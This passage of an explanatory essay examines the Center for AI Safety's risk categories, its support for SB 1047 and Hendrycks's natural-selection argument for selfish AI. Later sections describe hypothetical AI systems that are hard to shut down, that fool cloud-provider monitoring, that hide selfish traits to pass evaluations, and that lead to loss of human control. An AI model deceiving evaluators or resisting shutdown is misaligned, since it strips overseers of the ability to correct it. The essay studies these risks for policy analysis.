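# The Center for AI Safety's structural account of AI risk and its support for rules on individual models

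## The organization, the two kinds of risk and the question

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale and tries to persuade governments and companies to act on the danger. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist trained at Berkeley, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In 2024 CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

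CAIS researchers have also written papers that attribute much of the catastrophic risk from AI to races between companies and between states, and to failures inside the organizations that build AI. SB 1047 covered a developer once one of its models passed a certain size and cost. It is not obvious how such a rule would slow a race, or why people with this view of the danger supported it.

### A charity and a lobbying arm

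The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives its mission on its *About us* page as reducing "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence" and divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. The research looks for dangerous behavior in AI systems and for ways to remove it. Field-building includes courses, fellowships, competitions and a computing cluster that about 20 outside research labs use. Advocacy covers public awareness and technical advice to policymakers and companies. In the summer of 2023 the main funder was Open Philanthropy, a charity with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Dan Hendrycks told The Boston Globe, in *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, that he had never been an adherent of the movement. CAIS has since grown. According to its announcement *CAIS names former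 xAI leader Devin Kim president*, it has a new president, with Hendrycks remaining executive director, and a new Washington body, the Frontier Security Institute, which is meant to connect AI developers with national security agencies.

The Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself in its website's terms of use as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a charity under American tax law. That status limits its lobbying. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress, explains that lobbying may not make up a substantial part of a charity's activities. Charities can choose a numerical limit instead, which lets them spend up to 20 percent of their first $500,000 on lobbying free of tax, and a shrinking share of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million a year regardless of size. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization has no such limit.

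Lobbying means attempting to influence legislation, which the IRS, the federal tax authority, defines to include bills in state legislatures. Nonpartisan research generally doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does discussion of a broad social problem that doesn't address specific legislation. A charity can therefore publish papers about catastrophic risk without using its small lobbying allowance, but any money it spends promoting a particular bill in the California legislature counts against that allowance.

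The Center therefore has a second body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that calls itself a nonpartisan advocacy organization. Cause IQ, a database built on nonprofit tax filings, dates it to July 2023 and lists two employees and revenue of about $719,000 for that year. The Action Fund, not the charity, co-sponsored SB 1047, along with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it, while its author is a legislator, in this case Senator Scott Wiener.

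The puzzle remains even though one organization published the papers and a different one backed the bill. Hendrycks is the first author of the main paper, and he helped craft the bill, according to Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025). The two organizations differ in tax status, which determines who could lobby for the bill but not whether the bill suited the papers' diagnosis.

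### What makes a risk structural

The idea of structural risk is older than CAIS. In 2019 most people who wrote about the dangers of AI divided them into misuse, where somebody uses a system for a bad purpose such as faking a voice in a fraud, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, to the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The causes often lie further back, in the incentives of everyone involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a third, structural perspective.

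Their plainest example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a person. Commentators first treated it as a technical accident and blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

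Nobody in this story wanted to hurt anyone, and the vision system worked. To find what would have prevented the death, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking how much the danger would fall if one person behaved differently. Misuse can be reduced by changing the malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, and accidents by having a more careful engineer. A risk is structural to the extent that neither change would make much difference, because the next person in the same position would face the same pressures. They compare it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. This is a matter of degree, and they allow that more and better engineers might have helped at Uber too.

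The technology also influences the situation around it. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles, nuclear-armed states might feel they had to strike early in a crisis, even though no AI system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one.

CAIS uses "structural" more narrowly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and labels each by its type of cause. Only the AI race is labeled "environmental/structural". It is competition that pushes companies or states to deploy AI in unsafe ways, although this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks come from how a developer is run (its safety culture, security and decision-making). The paper labels them "accidental" because organizations have catastrophic accidents even when nobody is competing with them,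 as happened at the state-run Chernobyl plant.

This distinction is reasonable, but it splits the Uber case between two categories. Fear of looking worse than a competitor belongs with the race, while fear of the new boss looks like an organizational failing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat both the career pressure inside the company and the market pressure outside it as part of the structure. The same law can therefore count as structural under their wider definition but not under CAIS's. A statute that forced AI companies to protect employees who raise safety concerns would act on a structural cause in the wider sense, but CAIS would class it as acting on a cause of accidents and leaving the race unchanged. Structural risk in the wider sense is risk from the incentives and institutions around AI, rather than from one faulty system or one ill-meaning user. CAIS singles out one part of it, the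 AI race, and lists organizational risk separately.

The labels also imply different amounts of blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people who call a product failure an accident still tend to blame the maker, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. Calling a failure structural suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong, but legislators generally need somebody to hold responsible.

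### What a rule can take hold of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. This definition is too vague for a statute, because the frontier moves every few months and people disagree about how to measure capability. Lawmakers have often used a compute threshold instead, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. More computation has tended to produce more capable models. Developers also know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts, so duties can begin before the model exists.

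SB 1047 used a computing threshold to help define the "covered models" it applied to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that March, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. That draft of the bill defined a large computing cluster as one that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach the threshold. The draft also covered models below the threshold that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks, and the final version added a cost test.

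Rules with a trigger like this are model-centric, but rules can also target uses, companies or markets. A rule on a use applies to what people do with a system, whatever its size. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one when they ask nuclear-armed states to make clear that a human must always make the decision to launch. A rule on a company, known as entity-based regulation, applies to the developer as a whole. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits and assessments of AI developers based on their revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer could not avoid that kind of rule by training a somewhat smaller model. A rule on a market changes the terms on which companies compete, for instance by controlling how they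 set prices.

Real bills mix these. The March draft of SB 1047 would have required developers selling access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and barred them from setting prices anticompetitively. It would also have made developers put senior staff in charge of their safety protocols and barred them from retaliating against employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. Those duties concern how a company is run, although a model's size triggers them. A good deal of confusion about SB 1047 comes from mixing up what triggers a rule with what it requires.

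### The apparent gap

The center's support for rules on individual models may seem to conflict with its account of AI risk. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that competition can defeat good intentions. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with many employees who sincerely care about safety, and write that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". When the extinction statement came out, Hendrycks told Fox News, in *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, that AI could pose such a risk in part "because we're currently locked in an AI arms race". If that is right, a law requiring checks that each large model is safe enough seems to intervene late in the process. Every company could pass and still be hurrying to build the next model before its rivals do. The law might never apply to companies and armies in other countries.

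The Center's structural account of AI risk may be compatible with its support for rules on individual models. The race is only one of four sources of risk in the paper. Another is a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, and checking the model is an obvious precaution against that. A rule on models also binds every developer above the threshold and within the state's jurisdiction at the same time, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves recommend "shifting people's behavior in a coordinated way" when a situation pushes people toward risk.

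Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rules that sound a lot like SB 1047, but they propose most of them for risks other than the AI race. Their chapter on malicious use calls for legal liability and for proof that a model poses minimal risk before its developer releases it openly, and their discussion of organizations calls for audits. For the race, they first suggest safety regulation, because it holds all developers to a common standard and so keeps them from cutting corners. Such regulation could set a common standard without making a model the trigger. They also suggest international coordination and possible direct public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project of many nations modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A California bill could do little about either.

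Or the bill may have been a first step, the most that its backers could hope to pass. A state cannot sign treaties with China, and the AI industry has money and political allies. Even this bill was vetoed, and Hendrycks told Observer that pushback from Silicon Valley was to blame. But this explanation is easy to offer after the fact, because almost any mismatch between a diagnosis and a remedy can be attributed to politics. It needs evidence from the time, such as a broader plan that the sponsors had to cut down, or from what they asked for later. The Action Fund's present list of priorities is mixed evidence. It includes American leadership toward global cooperation on safe AI, which bears on the race between states, but also American leadership in chip manufacturing, which on its face would help the United States compete in that race.

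The remaining possibility, which would matter well beyond CAIS, is that an analysis of races and institutions may be hard to write into law. A statute has to specify who must do what and give officials a way to check compliance. A race involves many companies and governments, and no single one of them can be ordered to stop it. A legislator who fully accepts the structural analysis might still regulate models, because officials can measure a training run.

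Zwetsloot and Dafoe only partly support this idea. Within a country, they write, legislatures, agencies and courts often do change structural pressures, through regulation and liability that everyone knows about and grudgingly accepts. The usual obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. They are much less hopeful about relations between countries, because no authority stands above states. Collective norms would require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on limits, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. They still count the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success. If they are right, structural pressures should be hardest to regulate in the race between states and much easier to regulate among companies under a single government.

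## The categories of risk in CAIS papers

Dan Hendrycks began sorting the dangers of AI into categories before CAIS existed. The categories changed over three papers. The first, from 2021, had authors at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, and the second, from 2022, had authors at Berkeley and the University of Illinois. Only the third, from 2023, came out under the center's name. Between 2021 and 2023, competition between developers went from a reason to do technical research to its own category of risk. The papers also began to propose laws, several of which would regulate individual models.

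### Systemic safety as a research problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) names four problems for researchers in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Robustness means that a system keeps working in unusual situations and under attack. Monitoring means detecting misuse and finding abilities that nobody knew a model had. Alignment means building systems that pursue human values, which are hard to write down. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use the system.

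An influential 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues dealt mainly with robustness and alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the 2021 list as taking a broader view of safety because the list added monitoring and systemic effects.

In the 2021 paper, "systemic" had the narrow meaning of using machine learning to reduce hazards around machine learning. The paper developed two examples. One was software that detects intruders and repairs insecure code, since an attacker who breaks into a computer can take control of the AI running on it. The other was forecasting tools for political leaders and military commanders. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that although nuclear weapons were a dependable technology during the Cold War, misunderstandings between governments still brought the world close to catastrophe. They also considered policy work essential, but they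 focused on technical work because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

The 2021 paper's introduction gave competition as a reason not to leave safety to markets and regulators. Boeing made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors and put pressure on inspectors, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators may cut corners too, under pressure from lobbyists or for fear of falling behind other countries. The paper proposed more research, because companies have less reason to skimp on safety if it costs less, and regulators can set higher standards once somebody has built the tools to meet them. It thus assumed that competition would continue and looked for ways to make it less dangerous. It already treated technical safety tools as something a regulator could one day require.

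### A wider meaning in 2022

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently cutting short humanity's potential) takes a broader idea of systemic safety from engineering. Older methods of accident analysis look for a root cause that sets off a chain of events. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this misses too much in complex systems, where causes feed back on each other and many conditions contribute to a failure. They see safety as a property of a whole "sociotechnical" system, which includes the machine and the people, organizations and rules around it.

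CAIS's list of factors that contribute to AI risk includes a developer's safety culture, the staff and computing power its safety team gets, the cost of safety features, the judgment of its leaders, competitive pressure and regulation. A researcher could therefore reduce risk without fixing a particular fault in an AI system, for instance by making a safety feature cheap enough that companies would use it.

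To connect these factors, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow an equation from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment research reduces hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety acts on all three.

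The equation is only a way of organizing ideas, since the multiplication signs just mean that the factors interact. An extended version divides the result by the ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a powerful AI, their ability to cope may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that existential risks are limitlessly great. That may be a reason for caution, but if every existential risk is limitless, nobody can use the equation to decide whether to worry more about a race or about a terrorist.

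The 2022 paper also sorts risks by scale, according to whether they concern a single AI system, an organization's ability to operate it safely, or the institutions of society as a whole. An AI arms race is a societal risk, but competitive pressure that leads a company to undervalue safety is an operational risk, listed with a poor safety culture. This scheme would have put both pressures on Uber's engineers, from competitors and from their new boss, in the same category, but CAIS put them in separate categories a year later.

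Policy was still outside the paper's scope, but regulation comes up in two places. The first is a questionnaire for researchers about their own work, which includes a question on whether a safety method sacrifices much capability or economic value. If it does, competition will probably discourage its use, and Hendrycks and Mazeika take this as evidence that it isn't viable "without firm regulations to require it". Elsewhere they advise researchers to have methods ready for a crisis, when governments may suddenly be willing to act. Their example is anomaly detection, which flags unusual behavior by an AI system or its users and might by then be simple and reliable enough to write into regulation.

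Systemic safety also gained a third research area, cooperative AI, which aims to build systems that can help people or other AI systems get out of unwanted situations that none of them can escape by acting alone. A race is one such situation, and in 2022 the proposed response was still technical.

### The four categories of 2023

The *Overview*, written for the general public, no longer has systemic safety as a heading. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use their four categories, including malicious use and rogue AIs (systems that pursue goals against human interests). They assign each category a type of cause, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for these types.

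*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways a particular AI system can come to be dangerous. It lists four causes, each of which can act before or after deployment, making eight pathways. CAIS kept little more than the labels from this scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited.

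| Category in the *Overview* | Cause | Closest heading in Yampolskiy | Examples under that heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | On purpose | Military robots, sabotage, hacked systems |
| AI race | Environmental/structural | Environment | An AI received in a signal from space, a cosmic ray that flips a bit |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | By mistake | Software bugs, goals that conflict with human values |
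| Rogue AIs | Internal | Independently | An AI that improves itself and abandons its rules |

The race fits Yampolskiy's taxonomy worst, because the taxonomy has no heading for competition between developers. By "environment" he meant freak events outside anyone's design. He also classed badly chosen goals as design mistakes, while the *Overview* discusses them under rogue AIs. Yampolskiy thought the most dangerous AI was one that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, whereas the CAIS authors worry most about races. The citation therefore gives the four causes a precedent in earlier work but does not support the emphasis on competition.

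The *Overview* calls all four categories of risk "proximate causes" in its conclusion, which is an odd description of a race. A race causes harm indirectly, by leading a company or an army to do something dangerous, so it is the kind of background cause that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look for.

The CAIS scheme is distinctive in having a separate category for the way developers are run. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the CAIS scheme beside several others. One divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and another into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In those schemes, the risks from a badly run company would have to be classed as malfunctions or mistakes, or included in the systemic or structural risks. CAIS gives them their own chapter, with remedies for companies to adopt.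 *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in Hendrycks's later textbook, the AI Safety Book, keeps the same four CAIS categories.

### How a race can end in an attack

Near the end of the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe how one risk can lead to another. In their example, a company racing to develop AI cuts spending on information security, and one of its systems leaks. Someone with malicious intent is then more likely to obtain the system and use it. The race increases an organizational risk, which makes malicious use more likely.

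A single catastrophe can belong to three categories. If an attacker used a model leaked from an AI company to make a pathogen, an investigator could blame the attacker, the company's poor security, or the competition that made good security look too expensive. All three explanations would be true, but they would support different laws.

This chain of events could be interrupted at several points. A security standard that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of skimping on security. Once a model has leaked, the company can no longer control who uses it, because the thief can copy it for almost nothing, but the leak would be less dangerous if the model had never had the harmful ability. For general-use systems, the *Overview* recommends keeping biological data out of the training material or removing biological capabilities afterwards. This wouldn't slow the race, but it would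 make one of its likely consequences less deadly. That is probably the best reason to think that someone who blames races for catastrophic risk could sensibly support rules on models.

The same events can happen without a race, though. In the *Overview*'s fictional story about bioterrorism, a biotechnology startup shares a model with approved researchers. The model leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions. No competitor appears in the story. A world with no AI race would still need some protection against this.

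A second example is a feedback loop. A hurried research team at a company with weak safety practices mistakes an advance in general capability for an advance in safety. More capable models arrive sooner, which adds to the competitive pressure and leaves less time to learn how to control them. Eventually somebody releases a powerful system that nobody can control. Checking each finished model would be less useful here, because the checks would have to keep up with a process that keeps producing more capable models.

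In the third example, a military one, an arms race produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, so losing control of an AI does more damage. The examples are hypothetical sequences without probabilities. They make it plausible that the four risks are connected, but they don't show how often a race would start such a sequence.

### The most likely cause of existential catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless rank the AI race first among their four categories of risk. At the end of their discussion of military and corporate competition, they write that the "most likely cause" of an existential catastrophe would be a failure to end these races through cooperation. They present this as their view and give no estimate for any of the four categories, so a reader can't check the comparison.

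The judgment might mean that competition itself leads to the catastrophe, as companies and armies hand more and more control to AI systems until people can't take it back, or that a race is usually in the background, even when the last step is a leak or an attack. A rule that prevents the leak or the attack reduces the danger from the race on the second reading, but does much less on the first, because the outcome can be terrible without anyone breaking a rule or misusing a model. The surrounding text favors the first reading, since it is about conflicts between each competitor's interests and everyone's, and the new institutions needed to resolve them. The examples of connected risks, which come much later, fit the second.

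The ranking also covers only existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover. A pandemic that killed millions would not necessarily be existential, and the *Overview* calls malicious use one of the most severe threats of the coming decades. Someone who wanted to prevent the deaths of millions, and not only the end of humanity, could reasonably give misuse a higher priority in legislation.

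The *Overview* ends with a call for both "targeted" and "broad" interventions. Targeted interventions, such as technical research on controlling AI, are aimed directly at existential risk. Broad interventions also address present harms and smaller catastrophes, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated power, which could grow or combine into something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a society that gets used to these harms will drift into greater danger. They count the social and legal measures in their paper as broad interventions, including developers' liability for the harm their models do. The term therefore covers rules on models as well as structural reforms such as treaties.

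### Remedies for malicious use and rogue AIs

The chapters on malicious use and rogue AIs contain many of the rules on models. To counter malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues first propose restricting access. Developers would keep their most dangerous systems on their own servers, let customers use them only through a controlled service, and check who the customers are. Export controls or features built into chips could limit access to computing power. Developers would also have to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before open-sourcing it (publishing it for anyone to download). Systems with biological capabilities would get extra scrutiny.

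The *Overview* acknowledges that restricting access has a serious drawback. If only a few companies or governments control the most powerful AI, they could use it for surveillance and propaganda, and a dictatorship with such tools might last indefinitely. The *Overview* therefore recommends balancing the danger of giving dangerous systems to everyone against the danger of leaving them to a few. It doesn't say exactly where to strike that balance, so a legislature would have to decide.

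The second legal remedy is liability for developers of general-purpose AI. Users can adapt such a system to many purposes, some of them harmful, but the developer usually has more control over it and is better placed to prevent harm. One option is strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage even if nobody proves it was careless. Companies would then buy insurance, and their prices would come closer to the full cost of their products to society. Liability should work best for harms of moderate size. No AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit can't be the only protection against one.

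To address rogue AIs, the *Overview* relies more on technical research, including ways to detect dishonesty in a model and remove hidden dangerous abilities. It also proposes that, until research conclusively demonstrates safety, companies should not let AI systems pursue open-ended goals in the real world, such as "make as much money as possible". They also should not deploy AI where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, as in critical infrastructure.

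Two further proposals involve parties other than the developer. One would make cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, legally liable for what runs on their machines. A provider that found an unsafe AI agent on its servers could shut down the part of its system that the agent was using. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this works poorly against an AI that can fool the monitoring. The other proposal is a "symmetric international off-switch", with which the United States, Britain, China and other countries could quickly deactivate AI systems around the world. It would require much more monitoring of AI development than exists now, and rivals would have to agree on when to use it. The paper lists the off-switch under rogue AIs, but it depends on cooperation that a race between states makes difficult.

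The *Overview* also proposes rules on models in its chapter on organizations. It recommends that companies provide evidence that their plans for a new system are safe before training begins, including predictions of what the system will be able to do. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter announcing the paper listed audits of new models before release and stronger legal liability among its main suggestions. All this was public in 2023, the year before SB 1047, so the bill's supporters could back rules on models without abandoning the analysis.

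In its website summary of the paper, CAIS included only some of the proposals. It kept restricted access, developer liability and proof of minimal risk before open-sourcing, but left out the international off-switch and liability for cloud providers. These omissions don't necessarily mean CAIS was avoiding ambitious proposals, because it also kept international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, which are at least as ambitious.

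The proposals also lack a compute threshold that a legislator could have used. They apply instead to the "most dangerous" models, to those with biological capabilities, or to those that are "general-purpose". These descriptions match the danger more closely than a threshold would, but they are harder to apply before training begins.

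## The argument from competition and natural selection

The *Overview* ranks the AI race first among its four risks, and much of its account of where a race could lead comes from Dan Hendrycks's solo paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks argues that competition spreads the AI systems that compete best, whether or not they serve people. One careful company can't prevent this. If it builds systems that put human interests first, other companies can build systems that don't, and customers may prefer those.

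The first premise of this selection argument is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and the second is that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal) will probably be selfish. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk was about a single powerful AI with a badly chosen goal, whereas Hendrycks looks at a population of AI systems and asks which kinds will become common.

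### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection doesn't require genes or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Microsoft once gave Internet Explorer a large advantage by stopping users from removing it, but people left as it fell behind. The design of Google's Chrome spread so well that Microsoft built Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology.

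Hendrycks thinks AI meets the conditions just as easily. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many different systems. Developers build new models out of old ones and imitate their competitors, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some systems also gain more users than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.

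An appendix gives a stricter version, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a population with separate generations, a trait evolves by natural selection if individuals vary in it, if the trait helps cause some of them to leave more information behind than others, and if the variation persists without a developmental bias. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. A standard form is:

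Change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies, and Δz is the change in the trait during copying. The covariance term measures selection, the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures the effect of changes to the trait during copying.

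Suppose half of all AI agents are hard to switch off, and companies make three copies of each of these for every two copies of each other agent. In the next generation, 60 percent will be hard to switch off. After ten generations, about 98 percent will be, although nobody set out to build such agents. But if developers retrained one in six of the hard-to-stop copies in the first round to remove the trait, they would cancel the effect of selection in that round, and the share would stay at 50 percent.

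Hendrycks gives no estimate of either term for AI. He acknowledges that the three conditions only make the risk a question of degree, and that the pressure depends on how quickly AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their makers compete. This qualification matters a great deal because the conditions are so easy to meet that his own examples include musical genres and car designs, which don't threaten to displace humanity. He replies that car designs are not agents and can't act on their own. Most of the danger therefore has to come from what AI agents can do and how strong the competition is, and the three conditions don't determine either.

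### Selfishness without intent

In this argument, an individual is "selfish" if its behavior spreads its own information at the expense of others, regardless of its intentions, if it has any. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke has no ill will toward the ant. In the same sense, an AI system that puts people out of work by automating their jobs is selfish, even if it doesn't know what a person is. An AI that helps other AI systems but not humans also counts as selfish, because similar systems share much of the same information.

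More worrying traits could spread in the same way. An AI system might appear more useful than it is, and customers who couldn't tell the difference would keep buying it. It might become so embedded in a company's daily work that nobody wanted to turn it off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it will sometimes get better results for its owner.

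This definition makes the premise about selfishness easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming. A spreadsheet program that replaces bookkeepers would seem to qualify as selfish. Hendrycks says in the appendix that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve seeking power or preserving oneself, since a worker bee that dies defending its hive also spreads its own information. To get from selfish AI to a catastrophe, he also has to argue that the systems will be more capable than people and that people will have given them control of important things. He does, but largely on grounds that have little to do with evolution, such as the speed of computers and the savings from automation.

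Hendrycks also considers why evolution might produce kinder machines, given that humans and other animals often cooperate. He replies that people return favors because they expect something back, and humans may have little to offer an AI that can do everything better. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to each other than to us. Intelligent machines might discover moral truths, but this would protect people only if such truths exist and are good for humans, and the machines act on them. These replies are fairly persuasive as reasons not to count on kindness, but they don't show that a developer couldn't build it in. Whether a developer could depends on how much control developers have over what gets copied.

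### Leaders who accept a risk of extinction

A race can also be dangerous when everyone understands the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could lead to extinction. If they hold back, they expect a 99 percent chance of losing a war to an opponent who doesn't. Many leaders see war as a struggle for survival, so a rational leader might accept the 10 percent risk. The selection paper has an almost identical example, in which holding back makes defeat certain.

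If we assume for simplicity that automation would win the war unless it caused extinction, the leader is choosing between a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 99 percent chance of defeat. Automation has the lower expected harm as long as extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. A leader who cares mainly about the nation might well accept that ratio, but someone who counted everyone on Earth almost certainly wouldn't. If both sides automate and their risks are independent, the total risk of extinction is about 19 percent, and neither side has gained an advantage.

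The conclusion depends mainly on the 99 percent figure. If holding back raised the chance of defeat by just ten percentage points, the gamble would make sense only to a leader who thought defeat at least as bad as extinction. The numbers are invented, but leaders have run comparable risks. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

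The leaders in this example see the danger and dislike it, but they go ahead because they don't trust each other. This is a problem of trust rather than evolution, so a treaty that each side could check might solve it. Selection can work without anyone seeing the danger, through thousands of ordinary decisions about which product to buy, and a treaty on weapons would do little about those decisions.

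### Similar arguments that don't need selfish AI

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told a story of this second kind in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In it, companies automate their management as well as their production, and the automated companies trade mostly with each other because people are too slow to keep up. They grow and prosper until they use up resources that humans need and machines don't. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it leads to the same outcome no matter who carries out each step. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its place. This resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk, which is that replacing one person wouldn't make much difference.

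Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles, a government might collect most of its revenue from automated companies and have less reason to listen to its citizens. People who lost influence in one area could then find it harder to keep it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their money to influence laws.

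In Hendrycks's version, competition makes the AI systems themselves more deceptive or harder to turn off. In the versions by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose control even if AI systems do more or less what their owners want, because the owners are competing and institutions no longer depend on human cooperation. These arguments are harder to answer with better engineering, since even a perfectly obedient AI could replace the workers whose labor gave them political power. The danger they describe is also slower and harder to identify, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

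### The domestication objection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows, because the outcome depends on who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders have often selected for gentleness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are close to the opposite of selfish.

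Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, traits pass from parents to offspring with small random changes, and nobody guides the outcome. In AI development, companies copy ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, and engineers deliberately redesign whole systems. Most importantly, people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated, at least so far. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection will occur, but needs a narrower one, limited to blind selection, to predict selfishness.

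Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in his appendix. He argues that people under competitive pressure don't choose freely, so if they select an AI to stay competitive, their choice is part of natural selection. A company might prefer a more transparent model but release a more profitable one. And even if one company breeds tame systems, a rival may not.

This reply counts against the idea that human control is enough, but it isn't an adequate defense of the prediction. Competition makes companies select for whatever their customers and governments reward. If customers want reliable products and courts punish dangerous ones, a competitive company will select for safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became much safer even though companies and countries competed over them. Hendrycks himself reports that American deaths in commercial aviation fell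 by 95 percent in 20 years.

Hendrycks and colleagues, however, give examples of competition reducing safety. They describe how Ford, facing competition from imported cars in the 1960s, set out to produce the Pinto in only 25 months, and the resulting car had a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. They also blame competitive pressure for the cost-cutting before the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. So competition can improve safety or reduce it. It seems to do more good when customers notice accidents and when companies have to pay for them or satisfy a regulator. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their optimism depends on such conditions.

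Their second dispute with Hendrycks is about deception. An AI that understood how people were judging it could hide its selfish traits and pass the test. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. I don't think that's quite fair to Hendrycks,

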